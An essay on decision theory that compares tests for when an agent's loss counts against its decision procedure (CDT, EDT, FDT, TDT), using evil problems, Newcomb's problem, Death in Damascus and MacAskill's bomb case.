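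One defender of LDT answered that anyone who built a rock to collect the $9 would average slightly less than $5, so an LDT agent does no worse in this game than anything its designers could have built instead. This is a good reason not to build rocks, but a natural rock still gets $9 from an opponent that would give an LDT agent only $5.

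## Which losses count against a decision theory

Nobody concludes from the natural rock's $9 that rocks make good decisions. We need a test for which losses count as evidence against a decision procedure. People who argue about these problems use at least five such tests, often without saying which.

### Five tests

According to these tests, a loss counts against an agent's procedure if:

1. the agent ends up with little (the payoff test);
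2. some other agent gets more in the same problem (the rival test);
3. another available act would have paid more (the better-act test);
4. some other agent still gets more when each agent faces the problem built against itself (the own-problem test);
5. the procedure earns less on average than a rival over the problems the agent expects to meet (the average test).

The better-act test has two versions, because when we suppose a different act, we can either hold the prediction or copy fixed or let it change to match the act. To apply the own-problem test, we replace the procedure named in the problem with whichever agent is facing the problem. If the problem names no procedure, the own-problem test gives the same result as the rival test.

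The table applies the tests to deterministic agents in four cases. In the universal problem, a predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take. In the needless flight, an agent pays $1,000 to flee from a Death who is never wrong. In Discrimination, a TDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, because the predictor leaves box B empty for any agent that runs TDT. In T's evil problem, an agent gets $100 if it acts differently from a copy of T and nothing otherwise, so T gets nothing.

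| Does the loss count? | Universal problem | Needless flight | Discrimination | T's evil problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff test | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rival test | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Better-act test, prediction or copy fixed | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Better-act test, prediction or copy changing to match | no | yes | no | no |
| Own-problem test | no | yes | no | no |
| Average test | no | yes, if such cases occur | depends how often problems name TDT | depends how often problems name T |

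All four agents fail the payoff test. Two get nothing, one loses $1,000, and the TDT agent gets $1,000 where others get $1,001,000. The last case shows this test's weakness, since $1,000 is "little" only in comparison with something else.

The rival test compares how different agents do in the same problem. In the universal problem, every agent gets nothing, so no agent does better than another. In Damascus, an agent that stays ends up $1,000 better off than one that flees, and in Discrimination, a CDT agent ends up $1,000,000 better off than the TDT agent. In T's evil problem, an agent that acts differently from T gets $100.

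The better-act test is whether another act would have done better with the prediction or copy held fixed. In the universal problem, the other box contains $100. Death is in Aleppo, so the agent that fled there would have survived in Damascus. In T's evil problem, the other act would have paid $100. But in Discrimination, the TDT agent has already taken the better act, because box B is empty and leaving box A behind would cost it $1,000.

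If the prediction or copy instead changes to match the act, the $100 in the universal problem moves to the box the agent leaves behind. In T's evil problem, the copy switches too, so T still gets nothing. Had the agent stayed in Damascus, Death would have been waiting there, but the agent would have saved the $1,000 fare. Nothing changes in Discrimination, because its predictor responds to the agent's code, not its act.

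In the universal problem and in Death in Damascus, the predictor already predicts the choice of whichever agent is present, so the own-problem test gives the same result as the rival test. Under the own-problem test, each agent in Discrimination would face a predictor that empties box B for users of that agent's procedure, and nobody could get more than $1,000. In the evil problem, each agent would face its own copy and get nothing.

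By the average test, the universal problem never puts one agent behind another, because every agent gets the same payoff. Each needless flight leaves an agent with $1,000 less than an otherwise identical agent that stays. The effect of evil problems depends on how common they are. Suppose a fraction p of all problems are evil problems for T and a fraction r are evil problems for a rival, and each agent gets $100 in the other's evil problems and nothing in its own. These problems add $100 × r to T's average and $100 × p to the rival's, so they put T behind only if p is larger than r. The same holds for TDT and Discrimination.

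The needless flight counts against the agent by every test. T's loss in its evil problem is harder to judge because it counts against T by the rival test but not by the own-problem test.

### Whether T's loss is an artifact

One can argue that T's loss is an artifact of how someone built the problem:

1. Every procedure has a problem built against it, in which it gets less than some rival.
2. If we rebuild T's evil problem around the rival, the rival's advantage reverses.
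3. An advantage that reverses when we change only the procedure named in the problem does not show that the agent with the advantage decides better.
4. So T's loss in its evil problem does not show that the rival decides better than T.

Fallenstein proved that every procedure in provability logic has such a problem. The short program with a copy of T can be used to show the same for any deterministic procedure that returns an act, but the claim can fail for procedures that choose at random. Even where the claim is true, it doesn't excuse T on its own, because some procedures can still be better than others even if they all lose on some problem.

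The claim about reversal is too strong. Opposite, the agent that tries to do whatever the copy doesn't, beats Left in the problem built on Left. In the problem built on Opposite, both get nothing, so Opposite's advantage disappears but does not reverse. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the rival has no advantage over T when each faces its own copy, because both then get nothing.

The weaker claim excuses fewer losses. Over the two problems together, Opposite gets $100 and Left gets nothing, because Opposite can work out what other procedures do, while Left ignores the rules. Left's loss is excusable only in the problem built on Left. The problem built on Opposite doesn't single Left out, and an agent with enough computing time could find the winning box.

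The remaining premise is that an advantage of this kind doesn't show that an agent decides better. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) draws an analogy to a flu treatment. If someone poisons all and only the patients who receive the treatment, a placebo will outperform it, but we learn nothing from this about how well the treatment works. Greene therefore sets aside problems whose rewards depend on which decision theory the agent uses.

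The analogy fits Discrimination better than it fits an evil problem, where nobody checks which procedure the agent runs. Greene's condition, read literally, does not exclude evil problems. A closer analogy is a town whose water contains a substance that harms anyone who has consumed the treatment's active ingredient, including people who got it from their food. A doctor in that town should prescribe something else. But a different substance in the water would have made a different drug harmful, so the results don't show which drug treats flu better.

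Some reversals reflect real differences between agents. A sprinter beats a marathon runner over 100 metres and loses to the same runner over 42 kilometres because the two races call for different abilities. Changing the name in an evil problem, however, leaves the task the same: to act differently from a given copy. It only changes which agent has to differ from itself, which no deterministic agent can do, however well it reasons.

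A causal theorist might still hold T responsible for its loss, because the prize is in the same place for everyone. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, attribute the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem to unequal "environmental fortune", much as Wells attributes it to unequal opportunities, and T's loss can't be explained that way. But bad deciding isn't the only explanation left, since T may have lost because it alone had to outwit its own copy.

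### Three objections

If we hold the copy's act fixed, an agent following T had a better act available. But a critic who counts this against T should be able to say what the agent ought to have done differently. "Take the other box" is no help, because if T's procedure included that advice, the copy would follow it too. The agent's choice of the worse act therefore does not show that a better procedure would have avoided the mistake in its own evil problem.

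This reply does not depend on functional decision theory. Spencer and Wells, who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, distinguish what an agent objectively ought to do from what it rationally ought to do. Objectively, it ought to take the act that would in fact bring the best outcome. Rationality requires this only when the agent has "stable access" to the answer, meaning that it can know that a particular act is best, and could still know this on the supposition that it takes that act. T has no such access in its evil problem. If it supposes that it goes right, it should conclude that its copy went right too, and that left was the better choice. So T has done what it objectively ought not to do, but has not violated this requirement of rationality.

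A more practical objection is that evil problems matter if they are likely, or if adversaries know which procedure an agent uses. They can also arise without an adversary. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower. The commuter believes that other commuters think like this one, so whichever highway the commuter chooses, the other is probably faster.

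Problems that are likely to occur do matter, and the average test shows how much. Suppose T earns $10 more than a rival in every ordinary problem and $100 less in every evil problem built against T. T falls behind on average once more than one problem in eleven is evil. Someone choosing a procedure for that environment should then pick the rival, as the doctor should prescribe a different drug. But this advice works only while adversaries keep copying T. If they copy whatever procedure the agent uses, every deterministic replacement will lose as T did. The agent would need to make random choices that the adversary can't foresee, as a forecaster does to keep its regret low.

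In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an engineer in a world where someone gives FDT agents bad options and CDT agents good ones. The engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. A commenter answered that no decision theory can solve a problem of this kind, so it hardly counts against FDT. These claims are compatible because the engineer is choosing what to build for one environment, while the commenter is considering whether the punished agent could have decided better.

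Causal theorists can't use T's excuse for Newcomb's problem. The excuse works only when a problem is defined in terms of a particular procedure, and Newcomb's problem isn't. Its predictor responds to each agent's own choice, and the CDT agent still does worse than agents who take only one box.

A causal theorist could try changing the rewarded act instead, so that the predictor fills box B for agents that take both boxes. CDT agents would then get $1,001,000, but so would EDT and FDT agents, because they would also take both boxes. Over the two problems, the CDT agent would still collect $999,000 less than either of the others. By contrast, the rival's lead over T disappears when each agent faces its own copy of the problem.

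This doesn't settle whether the CDT agent's loss counts. Causal theorists have a separate excuse, which Joyce's Rachel gives to Irene when she says that the million was never among Rachel's options. That excuse relies on holding the prediction fixed, which functional theorists reject. T can't use it in its evil problem either, because T could have taken the prize. Accepting one excuse therefore doesn't commit anyone to the other.

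### Losses that nobody can avoid

The excuse for losing a universal problem is simpler:

1. A loss counts against a procedure only if some possible procedure would have avoided it.
2. In the deterministic Death in Damascus, no possible procedure would have avoided losing the $1,000,000 that survival is worth.
3. So that loss counts against no procedure.

The first premise concerns possible procedures, not just the ones people use. If everyone in a town made the same mistake in addition, they would all lose money, but they could avoid the loss by learning to add correctly.

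A fault that all decision procedures share equally can't be a reason to prefer one decision theory to another. This holds even if every agent in the man's position decides wrongly, as Gibbard and Harper's view of regret might suggest, because whichever city he chose, he would have lived by going to the other.

Whether a loss is unavoidable depends on which agents and acts the problem allows. If a merchant sells a random coin for $1, an agent can use it to survive half the time, so about half of the $1,000,000 loss becomes avoidable. Greene concludes that a theory judged by how well its users do should recommend buying the coin. We therefore have to work out the unavoidable loss separately for each version of a problem.

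The argument doesn't cover the avoidable $1,000 an agent spends on fleeing. Greene makes the same distinction. When the two cities are equally pleasant, nearly everyone dies whatever their theory, so the case supports no theory. When one city is less pleasant, everyone still dies, but some spend their last day in the worse place, which counts against the theory they followed.

In the Frustrater, a problem from Spencer and Wells, a larger part of the loss is avoidable. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor divides $100 between the boxes. If it expects the agent to take one box, it puts all the money in the other, and if it expects the agent to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. Suppose the predictor never errs and the agent cannot randomise. An agent that takes a box then gets nothing, and one that takes the envelope gets $40. No agent can avoid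 losing $60 of the $100, but an agent that takes a box also loses $40 it could have had.

As with the merchant's coin, the usual causal calculation never favours the envelope, because one of the boxes always looks worth at least $50. Spencer and Wells nevertheless hold that rationality requires taking the envelope. Although they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, they count the $40 loss against a decision theory.

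An avoidable loss counts against a habit even if the habit gains more in other problems, unless telling the problems apart would cost more than it saves. An agent that always flees loses $1,000 in the deterministic problem but gains more than that in the version where Death errs twice as often about agents who flee. An agent that reads each problem's description can stay in the first and flee in the second, which avoids the loss and keeps the gain.

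### Disagreement about success

These arguments assume that payoffs can be evidence about whether an agent is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that assumption by asking what we would want for people we love. They argue that parents would be glad to hear that their daughter follows the theory that gets her the most of what she wants. If a different theory were correct, her parents would have reason to keep her from learning it.

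MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that what he would want for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she follows EDT. If he knew she did not have it, he would hope she follows CDT. In a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. The best procedure for a human brain to run would be a collection of rough rules rather than any of these theories, because their calculations are too demanding.

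He also finds the phrase "utility achieved" ambiguous. In some passages, Yudkowsky and Soares mean an agent's average utility if it faces a dilemma repeatedly. In others, they mean its expected utility at some unspecified time, or its utility in fair problems only. One of their own examples shows how much the choice of meaning can matter. A blackmailer can start a program that will cause an agent $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she makes this prediction about everyone who would pay and, by mistake, about 0.09% of those who would refuse.

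| Average loss | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who receive a blackmail letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Among all agents | $1,000 | $900 |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottom row, so refusing is better when the error rate is below 0.1%. (They say that an FDT agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but presumably mean 0.11%.) Schwarz prefers a comparison like the one in the top row. In a 2019 comment, he proposed judging theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He admitted that he could not prove that this test was better.

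Schwarz adds that an agent's success also depends on what it wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse to pay even under CDT, and blackmailers who knew this would leave them alone. Comparing this person's payoffs with those of a less proud FDT agent doesn't show which of them decides better.

Spencer and Wells reject payoffs as a measure of rationality only where agents have unequal fortune. In their Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses one of two buttons, one worth $100 and the other nothing, and gets an extra $5 for using the right hand. The predictor, who tries to put the $100 behind the other button, is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses but only 50% of the time about left-handed ones. Using the right hand brings 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and using the left brings $50. Because every agent chooses in a room with the same $105, Spencer and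 Wells blame right-handers' lower winnings on irrational choices, even though pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the $100 is.

Greene thinks a decision theorist should work like a scientist running an experiment, and that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which variable to change. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything causally independent of it, agents who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory early enough to affect the prediction, agents whose theories recommend taking one box get far more. Greene prefers to vary the theory, provided that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power. On this view, it would be odd if being rational made an agent do worse than agents who are otherwise identical.

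The approach has a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. They would win half the time by choosing at random, but a large majority say "heads", so pairs match much more often than that. Schelling held that the best rule people can find is a rational rule, "whatever its rationalization". Greene takes the same attitude to decision theories, but suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

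### Judging acts or policies

MacAskill thinks we can judge both acts and agents, and may reach different verdicts. In chess, checkmate settles who has won, but a player who wants to win needs other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a causal theorist can say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, at least if other people can tell who is one. On this view, a loss can count against an act without counting against the disposition that led to it.

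MacAskill's bomb example shows how much the two verdicts can differ. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box, even though the agent knows it will burn to death. He rejects this, arguing that an agent that knows the outcome of every act should choose the act with the best outcome.

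Defenders of the left box judge the agent's policy, and an agent that would take the left box even on seeing a bomb will almost never see one, and so saves $100. Its risk of burning is one in 10²⁴, so the policy is better on average for anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶. One commenter noted that the example leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the real agent can plan to go left when there is no bomb and right when there is one, so both sides agree that an agent who sees a bomb should take the right box. They disagree only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too.

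Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defends the policy view in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He measures success by expected utility according to the agent's prior, its beliefs before it observes anything. MacAskill objects that this standard would require someone who expected to like avocado sandwiches to choose avocado even after learning that they prefer hummus. Demski answers that a policy can respond to what the agent learns, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the prior than "always choose avocado".

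Demski also holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. Some defenders of updateless theories have since developed this idea into a condition on evidence. They treat a decision problem as a rule that takes a whole procedure and returns an outcome, and they disregard poor results if the beliefs given to the procedure don't match what happens when it is used. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, CDT agents all smoke if they enjoy it, so among them smoking is no sign of the lesion. A CDT agent that knows this can't believe that the reported correlation applies to it. The condition gives no reason to disregard T's poor result in its evil problem, because T correctly believes that the copy will act as T does.

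The same defenders reject the compromise of judging acts by one standard and policies by another. They argue that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose. An agent that would pay today to stop itself from choosing "rightly" tomorrow is working against itself, and good advice should not put it in that position. They accept that their own standard has a drawback, because an agent can apply CDT or EDT using only its present beliefs, but to find the best policy it also needs a prior, which the description of the problem does not supply.
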